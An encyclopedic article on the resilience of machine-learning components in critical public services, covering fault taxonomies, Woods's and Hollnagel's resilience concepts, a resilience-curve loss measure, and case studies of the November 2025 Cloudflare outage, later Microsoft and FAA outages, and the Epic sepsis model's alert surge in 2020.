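# Resilience of machine-learning components in critical government services

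## What resilience means for a machine-learning component

Engineers build a machine-learning component of a larger system by fitting a statistical model to past examples instead of writing out rules. Governments use such components in services that people depend on. The resilience of one of these services is its ability to withstand an adverse event, degrade safely if it must, recover, and adapt. Safety engineers developed this idea by studying settings such as spacecraft control rooms and hospital emergency departments, and much of it applies to services that use machine learning. Machine learning complicates resilience because a model can keep producing answers on time and in the right format long after those answers have stopped being correct.

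A government service is critical when its loss or corruption would endanger people's lives, health or income, or stop the state from doing its work. Weather warnings are an example. Since 2025, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies forecasts to national weather services, has run a machine-learned model alongside its physics-based one. Hospitals use models that score patients' records and alert staff to patterns resembling early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Civil servants use assistants built on large language models to search and summarise their mail and documents. In each case, the model's input comes from instruments, clerks or correspondents, and a forecaster, nurse or official acts on its output.

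A service can be more or less resilient than the model it uses. Warnings to the public may be more dependable when an alert forecaster checks a mediocre model's output than when nobody checks an excellent model's.

### Resilience beside security, reliability and robustness

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists "secure and resilient" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI in its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*. NIST calls an AI system resilient if it can "withstand unexpected adverse events" or unforeseen changes in its surroundings or use, or if it can keep its functions and structure through change and "degrade safely and gracefully when this is necessary". The definition also covers the system's surroundings, which matters in practice because they include the duty forecaster,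 the paper form and the telephone line.

Resilience differs from reliability, robustness and security. Suppose a model in a benefits office extracts the income figure from 10,000 scanned claim forms a day. Reliability means performing as required for a given time under given conditions, so the model gets the figure right all month on the forms the office expects. Robustness means that it can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances", so it loses little accuracy on creased pages or bad handwriting. Security means that nobody without authority can steal the model, plant false examples in its training data or submit a form built to fool it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a NIST draft open for comment until 18 December, catalogues such attacks, with a focus on AI agents. Resilience means that when the model fails anyway, claimants still get their money, perhaps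 a few days late.

NIST's own definitions are less distinct than these. Its account of robustness also includes minimising harm in unexpected settings, which is close to degrading safely. A paragraph after its broad definition of resilience, NIST narrows the term to a return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event, and treats it as a part of security. This narrow definition suits a power cut or a break-in, but it is a poor fit for the permanent changes in the world that make up much of the problem for machine learning, because they leave no earlier normal to return to.

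*Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems* (Mishra, Rao and colleagues, 2024) defines reliability as preventing failures before deployment and resilience as the ability to recover from them afterwards. This division is useful for a project manager, but it can mislead because, well before anything fails, someone has to save an earlier version of the model and train the staff who will take over its work.

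The framework is under revision. The White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove its references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. As of December 2026, NIST's web page for the framework still carries a notice of the revision and announces a planned profile for critical infrastructure. The Action Plan's instructions do not cover the definition of resilience, so it may well stay the same, but NIST has not yet published the new text.

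An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", though Dickey, in *AI by any other name?* (2026), notes that existing legal definitions stay the same for now. NIST has renamed its topic page *Super intelligence* but still lists the framework there under its old name. Readers of recent NIST documents can take "SI" to mean the same technology as "AI".

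### How a fault becomes a failure

Engineers have standard terms for how a breakdown spreads through a system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system's service as its behaviour as its users perceive it. A failure occurs when the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

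A fault can lie dormant until some input activates it and produces an error. The error may spread through the system or be overwritten, and it becomes a failure only when it reaches the service a user receives. A component's failure is a fault for the system that contains it, so the sequence then starts again in that larger system.

In the benefits office example, the model has learned to find the income figure partly by its position on the page. This is the fault, and it stays dormant as long as everyone uses the same form. When the ministry issues a new form with the boxes in a different order, the model reads the rent and enters it as income, which is the error. The component fails when it passes the wrong figure to the payment software, for which that figure is an external fault. The payment software has no way to handle this fault, so it calculates correctly from a wrong number and a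 family receives the wrong amount, even though nothing has crashed.

The new form is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to train a model and the data it receives in use. NIST warns that such data "can change over time, sometimes significantly and unexpectedly", with effects on the system that are hard to understand. Mishra and colleagues liken the process to ageing, but write that a model can age fast while ordinary machines degrade slowly. Their example is a model that classifies the mood of social-media posts and starts to misclassify them once the slang changes.

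The comparison with mechanical wear is useful up to a point. But unlike a worn bearing, an aged model has not changed since it passed its acceptance test. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the shift in input data activates a fault that was there from the start. Rerunning the old test on the old data will therefore not reveal the fault.

Their taxonomy also covers a system that meets its specification but still fails its users because the specification missed something. They note that such failures can be "subjective and disputable". An incomplete specification is close to the norm for a learned component. No document says what the model should do with a form that nobody has designed yet, so a collection of old forms has to serve as the specification.

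Failures also differ in whether they are signalled, meaning that a checking mechanism detects the failure and warns the user. In machine learning, a "silent failure" is one in which a system keeps answering but its answers have become wrong. In the taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues, this would count as an unsignalled content failure. They use "silent failure" for nearly the opposite case, in which a system delivers no output at all. Checking mechanisms can also fail, either by missing a failure or by raising a false alarm.

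Redundancy is the classic protection against faults, but identical copies protect a service only if they fail independently, as ageing hardware tends to. A design fault is present in every copy. If the benefits model runs in two data centres, the service will survive a fire in one of them, but both copies will misread the new form. Two different models trained on the same archive of old forms might well misread it too. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once. Avižienis and colleagues recommend separate designs for the redundant channels. For a model, that suggests a fallback that uses a different method, such as a written rule, a physical simulation or a person reading the page.

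### Woods's four senses

All of this assumes that designers can list the faults they mean to tolerate. Resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the 2000s, is the study of how people keep a system working when something happens that isn't on the list. David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and one of the field's founders, sorted the different meanings people gave the word resilience into four in *Four concepts for resilience* (2015): rebound, robustness, graceful extensibility and sustained adaptability.

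Rebound means returning to the earlier state after a shock. For the benefits office, this requires keeping the previous version of the model, knowing how to reinstall it, and having practised doing so. This is the right preparation for a botched software update, but it does not help with the new form, because the previous version has the same fault.

Robustness is the capacity to absorb a wider range of disturbances. For a machine-learning component, this requires training data and tests that cover more kinds of form, worse scans and rarer family situations. But designers widen the range to cover disturbances they have thought of. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, quotes Carlson and Doyle's finding that highly optimised systems are "robust to perturbations they were designed to handle, yet fragile to unexpected perturbations". He also argues that as systems grow in scale and interdependence,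 their average performance improves but the share of large collapses rises. He supports this with theory and examples, including the computer failures that halted online share trading in June 2018. This is a reason to look for the pattern in public services, but it does not show that the pattern holds there.

Woods coined the term "graceful extensibility" for the opposite of brittleness, and *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) is his short statement of the idea. Every system has a range of events it can handle. A brittle system's performance collapses when events exceed that range, while a gracefully extensible system extends its range because people bring in other resources and change their priorities. The danger to watch for is saturation, when current demands have used up all the capacity to respond.

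Suppose a benefits model processes 10,000 forms a day and passes the 5% on which its confidence is low to caseworkers, who can handle 600 a day. The caseworkers receive 500 forms a day and have room for 100 more. If a new version of the form raises the share to 6%, they have no spare capacity. At 8%, they fall 200 forms further behind every day. The office could truthfully write "human fallback in place" in its plans in all three cases, even though the fallback is overloaded in the third.

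Woods describes three ways this stretching breaks down, and each can happen in such an office. Responders can run out of capacity as problems cascade, like the caseworkers above. Groups can work at cross-purposes, as when the processing team lowers the confidence threshold to shrink its own queue and the appeals team has to handle the resulting mistakes. People can also get stuck in an outdated approach and keep citing last year's accuracy figures while complaints accumulate.

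Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep adapting through many rounds of change over years. It depends on whether the office can retrain the model or change supplier, and whether anyone will still know how to read a claim form when needed. In *Resilience is a Verb*, Woods places this capacity mainly in people, who notice that the plan no longer fits and work around it. When they do this well, their work leaves little trace, so managers who see a smooth service can easily cut the staff who keep it smooth. Such a cut is tempting when a model handles 95% of the forms.

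Woods also holds that strict pressure to follow rules destroys the initiative that adaptation needs. Public services can apply this only in part, because an official can usefully improvise a new route for scanned forms but would break the law by improvising a new entitlement. Woods acknowledges that initiative without direction leaves units working against each other.

A change that improves resilience in one sense may reduce it in another. The Energy Academic Group's *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, written for the US Department of Defense's energy planners, gives the example of composite power poles, which are more robust than wooden ones but more expensive and harder to restore. An agency that replaces a simple in-house model with a supplier's much larger one may be making a similar trade-off, in which fewer forms are misread in normal operation but the agency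 depends more on the supplier when something goes wrong.

### Hollnagel's four abilities

Erik Hollnagel, the field's other best-known founder, argues that a resilient organisation must be able to respond, monitor, learn and anticipate. Hollnagel (2010) adds that a system lacking any one of these abilities is not resilient, even if it excels at the others.

To respond to an incident, the benefits office needs a working fallback and a named person with the authority to switch to it. Practice in this area seems immature. In May 2026 NIST gathered more than 400 people from government, industry and universities to discuss AI incidents, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports gaps in preparedness and response. Remaining work includes updating NIST's incident response guidelines and clarifying the responsibilities of those who develop, deploy and use a model. Until those responsibilities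 are clear, a caseworker who sees rents recorded as incomes may not know whom to call.

Monitoring means watching for what could become a threat in the near term. For a model, this includes drift monitoring, which uses statistical checks to detect whether inputs, outputs or accuracy have moved away from a reference period. A server check would miss drift because the server still works normally. The chapter *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* (2011) lists "continuous stresses" along with disruptions and mishaps among the things a resilient system must cope with, and slow drift is one such stress.

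For Hollnagel, learning means understanding correctly what happened and why. Woods recommends that organisations study both their disasters and the surprises they handled well. In the benefits office, that might mean asking the caseworker who spotted the first wrong figure how she did it, then giving her colleagues the same view of the data.

Anticipation means looking further ahead. Hollnagel (2020) includes the effects of an organisation's own actions as well as long-term changes in demands and resources. The first of these applies to the example, since the ministry itself redesigned the form. A step in the design process to check which models read the form would have prevented what followed.

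The strict condition makes most sense when a component fails silently. If an office has an excellent fallback but no monitoring, its staff won't use the fallback because they won't know the component has failed.

### Whether anyone can measure it

One objection to using resilience as a standard is that the word has too many meanings. In 2004, Avižienis and colleagues protested the "unnecessarily confusing introduction of purportedly 'new' concepts" for things that dependability engineers had named long before. One of them, Laprie, later adopted the word himself in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, as a framework built on the older terms. Woods called the concept "hyper-popular". The International Risk Governance Center (IRGC) in Lausanne observed in 2018 that governments' use of the word had risen sharply, and asked how people could agree on core concepts without restricting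 useful research.

Because "resilience" is used loosely, a public agency can buy a spare server and correctly report that its resilience has improved, even though it has become less resilient in the sense that matters to claimants.

In response, Hollnagel proposes assessing the four abilities instead of measuring resilience as one quantity. His chapter *RAG – The Resilience Analysis Grid* argues that resilience is something a system does, so counts of accidents cannot measure it. Researchers at Central Queensland University have tried the method in a pilot, *Measuring Resilience Potentials* (2020), so it is at least practicable. However, the method assesses only potential, and the later chapter *RAG – the resilience assessment grid* acknowledges that an organisation may fail to realise its potential when the need arises. A good score before an incident is therefore limited evidence of how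 the organisation will perform during one.

Woods offers a measure closer to an engineering quantity, the risk of saturation, which compares the remaining capacity to respond with what present and future demands will require. In the benefits office, this is the gap between 500 forms and 600, which anyone with access to the queue can calculate.

*Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026), an experimental study by researchers in China and Singapore, takes this approach further by measuring three of Woods's senses of resilience in AI agents that carry out household tasks in a simulator. It measures rebound as the extra work an agent needs to get back on course after a disturbance, robustness as how much small changes in the instructions or conditions disrupt the agent's progress, and graceful extensibility as the highest level of stress at which performance stays acceptable.

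They tested ten methods of building such agents on 400 tasks. Two of the methods, Reflexion and CoPAL, succeeded in 56.3% and 55.8% of cases, but their recovery costs differed by a factor of 4.8. A buyer who compared only success rates would have missed that difference. Even among successful runs, physical disturbances roughly tripled the recovery cost.

The households were simulated, a language model did part of the scoring, and the researchers chose the thresholds for acceptable performance, so the figures are weak evidence about a hospital or a benefits office. They do show that the senses of resilience can be measured separately, and that doing so reveals differences that a single score hides. The researchers left out sustained adaptability because it was too hard to observe within a single run, so the complaint still stands for that sense.

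### The resilience curve

For a particular disturbance there is a simpler measure. Let Q(t) be the quality of a service at time t, from 0 (nothing of use) to 1 (full quality). Plotted through a disturbance, Q drops, stays low for a while and climbs back. The plot is the resilience curve, and the area between it and the ceiling at 1 is the loss:

loss = ∫ (1 − Q(t)) dt

The integral runs from the start of the disturbance to full recovery. If time is measured in hours, the loss is in service-hours, where one service-hour is what the service delivers in an hour at full quality.

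In one example outage, a service falls at once to 40% of its normal quality, stays there for 2 hours and then recovers evenly over the next 4. The shortfall is 0.6 for the first 2 hours, a loss of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 service-hours. During the recovery it shrinks evenly to 0, so it averages 0.3, and the loss is another 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 service-hours. The total loss is 2.4 service-hours.

Now suppose the benefits model misreads 10% of forms for 30 days without anyone noticing. Q stays at 0.9 for 720 hours, so the loss is 0.1 × 720 = 72 service-hours. That is thirty times the loss from the outage, even though Q fell six times as far at the worst point of the outage.

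Nearly all of the difference comes from how long each failure lasts. People notice a service at 40% within minutes because they cannot get through. When a tenth of the answers are wrong, each claimant sees one plausible letter, and only someone who compares many letters will see a pattern. The office would have to catch and correct the silent failure within 24 hours to limit the loss to the same 2.4 service-hours. Halving the model's error rate would help much less, because a failure that still went unnoticed for a month would lose 36 service-hours.

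The result also depends on how the operator defines quality. If the office defines Q as the share of forms it processes on time, Q stays at 1 for the whole month and the recorded loss is zero. Many ordinary dashboards use measures like this. For a service that uses a model, Q has to include whether the answers are right, so somebody has to keep checking a sample of them against the truth.

Even a loss of 72 is probably an underestimate. The formula gives wrong and missing answers the same weight, although a missing answer at least prompts the claimant to ask again. If a wrong payment does twice the harm of a late one, the loss doubles to 144. An average can also hide which claimants bear the loss. If the new form went first to a tenth of claimants, such as those in one region, Q is 0.9 for the office as a whole but 0 for those claimants.

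Recovery also includes correcting the wrong records, which takes longer than reinstalling or retraining the model. In 30 days the model has put 30,000 wrong figures among 300,000 records. Caseworkers who can handle 100 extra forms a day need 300 days to correct them, provided that the office can tell which records are wrong.

Another weakness of the curve is that it gives every hour equal weight. A two-hour loss of storm warnings has the same area on a calm night as it does when a hurricane is coming ashore. For such services, the loss needs to be weighted by what was at stake at the time. A short, deep outage can then easily count as worse than a long, shallow one.

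### Five questions

Each part of the curve has a cause that an investigator can look for, and the same goes for each link in the chain from fault to failure. For an incident that has happened, or a system that has yet to have one, five questions cover most of the ground:

1. What disturbed the system? It may have been a breakdown, an attack or a change in the world, and often there was a dormant fault that the event merely activated.
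2. How did anyone notice, and how long did it take? With silent failures, most of the loss builds up here.
3. What carried the service meanwhile? A fallback counts if it was independent of whatever failed and had the capacity for the load.
4. How did the service recover? This includes the correction of wrong answers that people had already acted on, and it may mean arriving at a new normal state instead of the old one.
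5. What did people change afterwards, and would the change help against a disturbance that does not resemble the last?

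## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025

Cloudflare is an American company whose servers sit between websites and their visitors. They store copies of pages close to readers, absorb attacks and try to distinguish human visitors from bots. About 20% of all websites use Cloudflare, according to figures from the survey site W3Techs cited in Privacy Guides' *Cloudflare Explains Plan for Resilience After Multiple Outages* (2025). On 18 November 2025, most of Cloudflare's core traffic stopped flowing for about three hours in the company's worst outage since 2019. The failure started in a file that feeds a machine-learning component. Cloudflare published a long report the same day, with times to the minute.

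### How a permission change stopped web traffic

The component belongs to a product called Bot Management, in which a model gives every request a bot score. Site owners can write rules that block requests whose scores suggest they come from bots. The model bases the score on "features", which are individual traits of a request, and a feature file lists the ones to use. Cloudflare's systems rebuild this file every five minutes and send it to every machine in the network, because bot operators change tactics quickly.

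Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to a database change its engineers made at 11:05 (all times are UTC). The program that builds the feature file queries this database for a table's columns. The table could be reached through a database called "default" or through an underlying one called "r0", where the data are stored. Before the change, only "default" was visible to the program, so it received each feature once. The engineers then gave users explicit access to "r0" as well, to apply limits to each user separately and prevent one bad query from slowing down everyone else. But the program's query did not specify a database, so it now returned the same features more than once.

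The core proxy, the software that routes traffic, reserves memory for up to 200 features. The model used about 60, but the file with the duplicates exceeded the limit. The programmers of the newest proxy had written it as if loading the file could not fail, so when it did, the program crashed and visitors saw an error page.

Cloudflare does not explain how the file exceeded the limit of 200 features. The company says the file doubled in size, but that would have raised the count from 60 to only 120. Elsewhere in the report, it writes that the number of rows "more than" doubled.

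In the terminology of Avižienis and colleagues, the imprecise query was a dormant fault that the permission change activated. The resulting oversized file was an external fault for the proxy, whose missing error handling was another dormant fault. Neither the oversized file nor the missing error handling would have caused harm without the other.

### Why staff suspected an attack

Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change gradually across a group of database machines. Every five minutes the query ran on one part of the group, producing a bad file if engineers had already updated that part and a good file if they had not. Each file went to the whole network, which therefore failed, recovered and failed again. This pattern is rare for internal errors but common in attacks. Once every database machine had the new permissions, every new file was bad and the network stayed down.

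The team had other reasons to suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's infrastructure, happened to go down at the same time, and some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both the page and Cloudflare's own systems. Staff were already worried about a recent series of very large floods of traffic from Aisuru, a network of hijacked devices. The first visible symptom was in Workers KV, a data store on which many other Cloudflare products rely, and the team spent time redirecting traffic and limiting accounts to relieve it.

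A gradual rollout normally makes diagnosis easier, because engineers can compare the machines that have the change with those that don't. In this outage the database change was gradual, but its output went to the whole network at once, so no part of it stayed unaffected long enough for engineers to make that comparison.

### One bad file, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one. Both versions received the bad file, but they failed differently.

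On the new version, requests that depended on the bot module returned error pages. The old version returned no errors, but the module gave every request a score of zero, which marks it as automated. Sites whose rules blocked suspected bots therefore turned away large numbers of real people, while sites that ignored the score worked normally.

This second case is a silent failure. Zero looks like a valid score, and a rule that blocks low scores was working as written. Cloudflare's chart of the outage would largely have left out these refusals, because it counts server errors and a site that refuses a suspected bot typically sends an "access forbidden" code instead.

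The old version was probably better for most purposes. It harmed only the sites that acted on the bot score, while the new version took down every site that used the bot module, including those that could have managed for an afternoon without it. But with the old version, nobody could distinguish "this is certainly a program" from "no score available". A separate value for a missing score would have kept the traffic moving and let each site owner decide in advance what to do when the score was missing.

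Both versions of the proxy depended on the same file, so this was a common-cause failure and neither version could fully replace the other. At 13:05 staff switched Workers KV and a login service called Access to the earlier version. They knew it had the same problem, but the effects there were milder, and errors fell across the products that relied on the two services.

### The times to detect, diagnose and recover

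Cloudflare's timeline makes it possible to divide the resilience curve into stages.

| Stage | Times (UTC) | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Change made, no errors yet | 11:05 to 11:28 | 23 minutes |
| Detection, from first errors to first automated alert | 11:28 to 11:31 | 3 minutes |
| Diagnosis, until staff were confident that the file was the trigger | 11:31 to 13:37 | 2 hours 6 minutes |
| Main recovery, until a good file was in place | 13:37 to 14:30 | 53 minutes |
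| Remaining repairs | 14:30 to 17:06 | 2 hours 36 minutes |

The main outage lasted 3 hours and 2 minutes by these figures, and the whole incident 5 hours and 38 minutes. The text of the same report puts the start at 11:20, which would add 8 minutes to both durations and increase the detection time from 3 minutes to 11. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), an improvement plan published a month later, gives the outage's length as about 2 hours and 10 minutes, which is roughly an hour too short by either set of times.

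Diagnosis took up more than two thirds of the main outage. A site on the new proxy whose requests all failed throughout would have lost about 3 service-hours by 14:30. With instant diagnosis, it would have lost 56 minutes, or a little over 0.9 service-hours. The true losses were lower because good files restored the service from time to time at first. Monitoring detected a problem within minutes, but staff still had not found the cause two hours later.

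The recovery stage was also uneven, with most of the time spent preparing the repair. Between 13:37 and 14:24, several teams worked on different repairs in parallel, stopped the production of new files and tested an old one. Sending the old file to the whole network then took 6 minutes, using the same fast distribution that had spread the fault.

Recovery after 14:30 was uneven. Many customers were waiting to log in to Cloudflare's control panel, and their repeated attempts overloaded it, making it partly unavailable again from 14:40 to 15:30. During the outage, tools that automatically add debugging information to errors had also used a great deal of processing power, which slowed the traffic that still got through.

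### What carried the service meanwhile

Some customers bypassed Cloudflare by changing their websites' entries in the domain name system, the internet's address book, to send visitors directly to their own machines instead of Cloudflare's. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), by ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring business owned by Cisco, recorded the first such changes at about 11:48, when Cloudflare publicly acknowledged the problem. More followed through the early afternoon. Most organisations seem to have waited for Cloudflare to confirm the fault before they acted.

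This fallback did not depend on whatever had failed, but it was slower and less protected. The social network X switched to its own servers at around 13:40. ThousandEyes measured the network delay rising from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds from Tokyo, and from 2.4 to 114 from Dublin. From Seattle, which is presumably nearer to X's servers, it only doubled, from 4.1 to 8.3. A visitor would hardly notice a single delay of a tenth of a second, but the delays add up on a page that needs many exchanges. The loss of Cloudflare's filtering was more serious. Organisations that bypassed Cloudflare exposed their own servers to whatever it had been keeping out, some of them for a day or longer.

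Krebs on Security (2025), a site that covers computer crime, lists useful questions for checking such improvisation: who approved the emergency changes, whether anyone plans to undo them, and what the "intentional fallback plan" will be next time.

Other customers could not switch away from Cloudflare because the control panel's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, which had also failed. Only those who were already logged in, or who had set up access for their own software, could change their settings. Switching away from a failing supplier is a weak fallback if it depends on that supplier's systems. Cloudflare's security systems also kept some of its own staff from the tools they needed for the repair.

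Neither Cloudflare nor ThousandEyes names a public service among those affected; the ones named are companies such as X, OpenAI and Anthropic. Because a fifth of all websites are behind Cloudflare, some government sites were very likely affected too, but these accounts do not establish which ones, for how long, or with what harm to the people who needed them. The incident is still evidence of how a machine-learning component can bring down the service around it. A benefits office whose online claim form sat behind the same bot filter would have faced the same failure even if it ran no model of its own.

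### What would have contained the failure

The simplest measure is to check the file before using it. Cloudflare's software checked customers' files more strictly than its own, and the company's first list of remedies included checking both in the same way. A check on this file could have counted the features, looked for duplicates and compared the result with the previous version, making the jump from 60 features to more than 200 in five minutes easy to spot.

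If the check fails, the obvious fallback is for the proxy to load the last known good version, meaning the most recent file that worked. This weakens bot detection only slightly, since a list of traits from five minutes or even three hours ago is still mostly right. In *Code Orange*, Cloudflare accepted that safe default settings would at worst have left it without the latest fine-tuning of its models. The old file becomes less useful as bots change, so someone has to notice that the proxy is still using it.

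Isolation limits the damage when a component fails anyway. The bot module ran inside the proxy, the program that carried all the traffic, so its crash stopped everything. *Code Orange* identifies the boundary between them as a second place where the failure could have stopped. The proxy could have been designed to pass requests on with a provisional classification if the module did not answer. A manual off switch serves the same purpose. If staff can disable a suspect module across the whole network, they can restore the service before looking for the cause. Once the team suspected the bot module, such a switch could have saved much of the 53 minutes that the main recovery took. It would have helped less in the two hours before that, when they were looking elsewhere, unless they had tried switching off modules one at a time.

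In a staged rollout, an operator sends a change to a small share of traffic and continues only if the results are good. Cloudflare did this for new software but not for configuration, the settings and data files that alter how software behaves. Configuration changes reached 90% of its servers within seconds. If the bad file had gone to 1% of traffic first, and an automatic check had withdrawn it after the same 3 minutes that detection took on the day, the loss across the network would have been 0.01 × 0.05 hours, or 0.0005 service-hours, compared with about 3 service-hours if everything had failed until 14:30.

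Distributing files gradually delays the response to new bots. If each new file takes half an hour to reach the whole network, many machines will use a list that is half an hour old, and an attacker with a new kind of bot will have that much longer to operate. Cloudflare had given this reason for distributing the file quickly. It later concluded that near-instant changes are often useful but rarely necessary.

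### Letting traffic through or blocking it

Designers still have to choose what the service does without the model when neither the old file nor the new one is good. When a check is missing, a system that "fails open" lets everything through, and one that "fails closed" blocks everything. On 18 November the new proxy in effect failed closed, although nobody had chosen that behaviour for a bot filter.

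Whether a check should fail open or closed depends on what it protects. Access, Cloudflare's login service, also failed closed that day. People who tried to log in got an error page instead of the application, while those already logged in could keep working. This was inconvenient but correct, because failing open would have let strangers into companies' internal systems.

Failing open is usually better for the benefits office's claim form. Three hours without a bot filter might let in some fake applications, but staff can remove them later as long as the office pays nobody before checking. Blocking users for that long could make a real claimant miss a deadline. The same office should fail closed on the page where claimants change the bank account that receives their money. It could also choose something in between, such as accepting claims but limiting how many can come from one address.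 Staff are unlikely to make these choices well during an outage, so the office needs to make them beforehand for each function.

### What Cloudflare changed

On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had finished its repairs, a second outage hit 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes. Staff trying to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, had changed a setting in an internal security tool. The change went everywhere at once, and a different program crashed on unexpected input, with no machine-learning model involved.

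Cloudflare (2026) reported in May that it had completed its programme. Most configuration changes now roll out in stages, and the network reverts them automatically if its health worsens. A proxy that receives an unreadable bot file will keep the old one, or fail open if it has none. The company has also begun to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, so that a bad update reaches non-paying customers first and important ones last. That order makes commercial sense, but a small public body on a free plan might not realise that it receives updates before other customers.

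Cloudflare also built backup ways to log in to 18 key internal services and rehearsed an emergency with more than 200 staff on 7 April 2026. Written engineering rules now forbid the coding shortcut behind the November crash, and AI tools check all new code against those rules.

The company says this work would have prevented both outages. That is plausible because the measures closely match the causes, but the company is judging its own repairs. The staged rollout and the rehearsal are the most likely to help with a different kind of failure, because neither depends on knowing in advance what will go wrong. Two outages a year later suggest the limits of even these measures.

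### Two outages without a model at fault

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft 365, the office software behind much of the world's email, failed in 74 countries. Microsoft (2026), in its post-incident report, blamed a hidden defect in the gateway servers that pass traffic to its email service. Three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. When servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy ones, which then failed too. Microsoft denied that AI had caused the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. Its AI assistant, Copilot, also went down.

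The defect had arrived in a July update and passed its tests. Engineers had run those tests mostly on weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and the defect was worse on machines with more (Constantin, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, 2026). A Microsoft executive also told customers that simulated traffic in the company's laboratories had not matched real conditions (Deccan Chronicle, *Bug Behind Microsoft Outage Lurked Undetected in Data Centres Since July*, 2026). This mismatch closely resembles distribution shift, though it occurred in conventional software.

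A staged rollout would not have caught this defect, which had run worldwide for more than three months without causing trouble. Microsoft also could not quickly return to a last known good version, because its normal methods for reversing a change did not work on one so old. Engineers needed about 15 hours to write and install a fix, according to The Register's account in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). Meanwhile, restarted servers failed again under the waiting traffic, much as Cloudflare's control panel had on a smaller scale.

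The next day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures across the country. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that a flood of connection attempts destabilised 17 of the agency's 22 en route control centres at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights, though it did not attribute all of them to the halt. On 30 November its network contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, aggravated by a recent switch from copper wire to fibre. Earlier in the month, while investigators were still testing the router, its manufacturer had said that the device worked as the installer had configured it. The FAA's public account still lists the root cause as under investigation.

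The network steadied after L3Harris manually isolated two sites, one in Texas and one in Arkansas. The FAA then switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers. The FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, describes the halt as a precaution. Air traffic control was right to fail closed, since an aircraft is safer on the ground than in the air without reliable control.

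Suspicion of an attack also recurred. Officials saw no sign of one, or of a link to Microsoft's outage, according to Konkel (2026), in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA's nationwide ground stop*. Yet two days after the halt the transportation secretary had still not ruled it out completely, and the FBI was helping with the investigation, as Ma (2026) reported in *Transportation secretary still doesn't totally rule out that a cyberattack may have...*

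Most of what went wrong at Cloudflare therefore has little to do with machine learning. Conventional systems also have dormant faults that routine changes activate, failures that spread between parts, and recoveries that stall under the backlog. AI outside these systems may be adding to the problem by finding flaws in old software faster than its owners can safely repair them. Geller (2026), in *'What the hell is going on?'*, expects businesses to struggle with this, and former security officials warn in DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026) that hurried fixes can themselves cause downtime. Cloudflare's December outage began with such a fix.

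Machine learning added two risks. The first is that a model that has to keep up with an adversary needs new inputs every few minutes. Cloudflare's engineers had classed these inputs as data, so they skipped the tests that new software had to pass. The second is that wrong answers are hard to recognise. If the duplicates had brought the file to 120 features instead of more than 200, it would have fitted in memory and nothing would have crashed. The model might then have scored traffic wrongly, depending on how it handled the repeated features, and a rollout system that checked only for crashes and error pages would have approved the file at every stage. To catch that, Cloudflare would have to monitor the scores, for instance by raising an alarm when the share of visitors classed as bots suddenly jumps.

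## Hospital sepsis alerts during the pandemic

In April 2020 the University of Michigan's public hospital turned off alerts from a commercial model that warned staff of possible sepsis. COVID-19 had changed which patients were in the hospital, and nurses reported more alerts than they could handle, although the software had not broken down.

The Epic Sepsis Model came from Epic Systems. More than half of US hospitals and health systems used the company's patient-record software, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from IHPI, the University of Michigan's health policy institute. Every 15 minutes, the model used the data in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100. At Michigan, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert.

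Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) described the case in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter to the New England Journal of Medicine. One of them, Karandeep Singh, chaired the committee that made the decision. They wrote that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. A fever in a hospital patient is normally a fair sign of a bacterial infection, but in April 2020 it was often a sign of COVID-19.

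### More alerts from fewer patients

To check the nurses' reports, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, collected the sepsis model's scores from four health systems, including Michigan's, between November 2019 and April 2020. They aligned the hospitals by the week of their first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first case, the 24 hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, the number of patients had fallen by 35% to 6,634 because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts had risen by 43% to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

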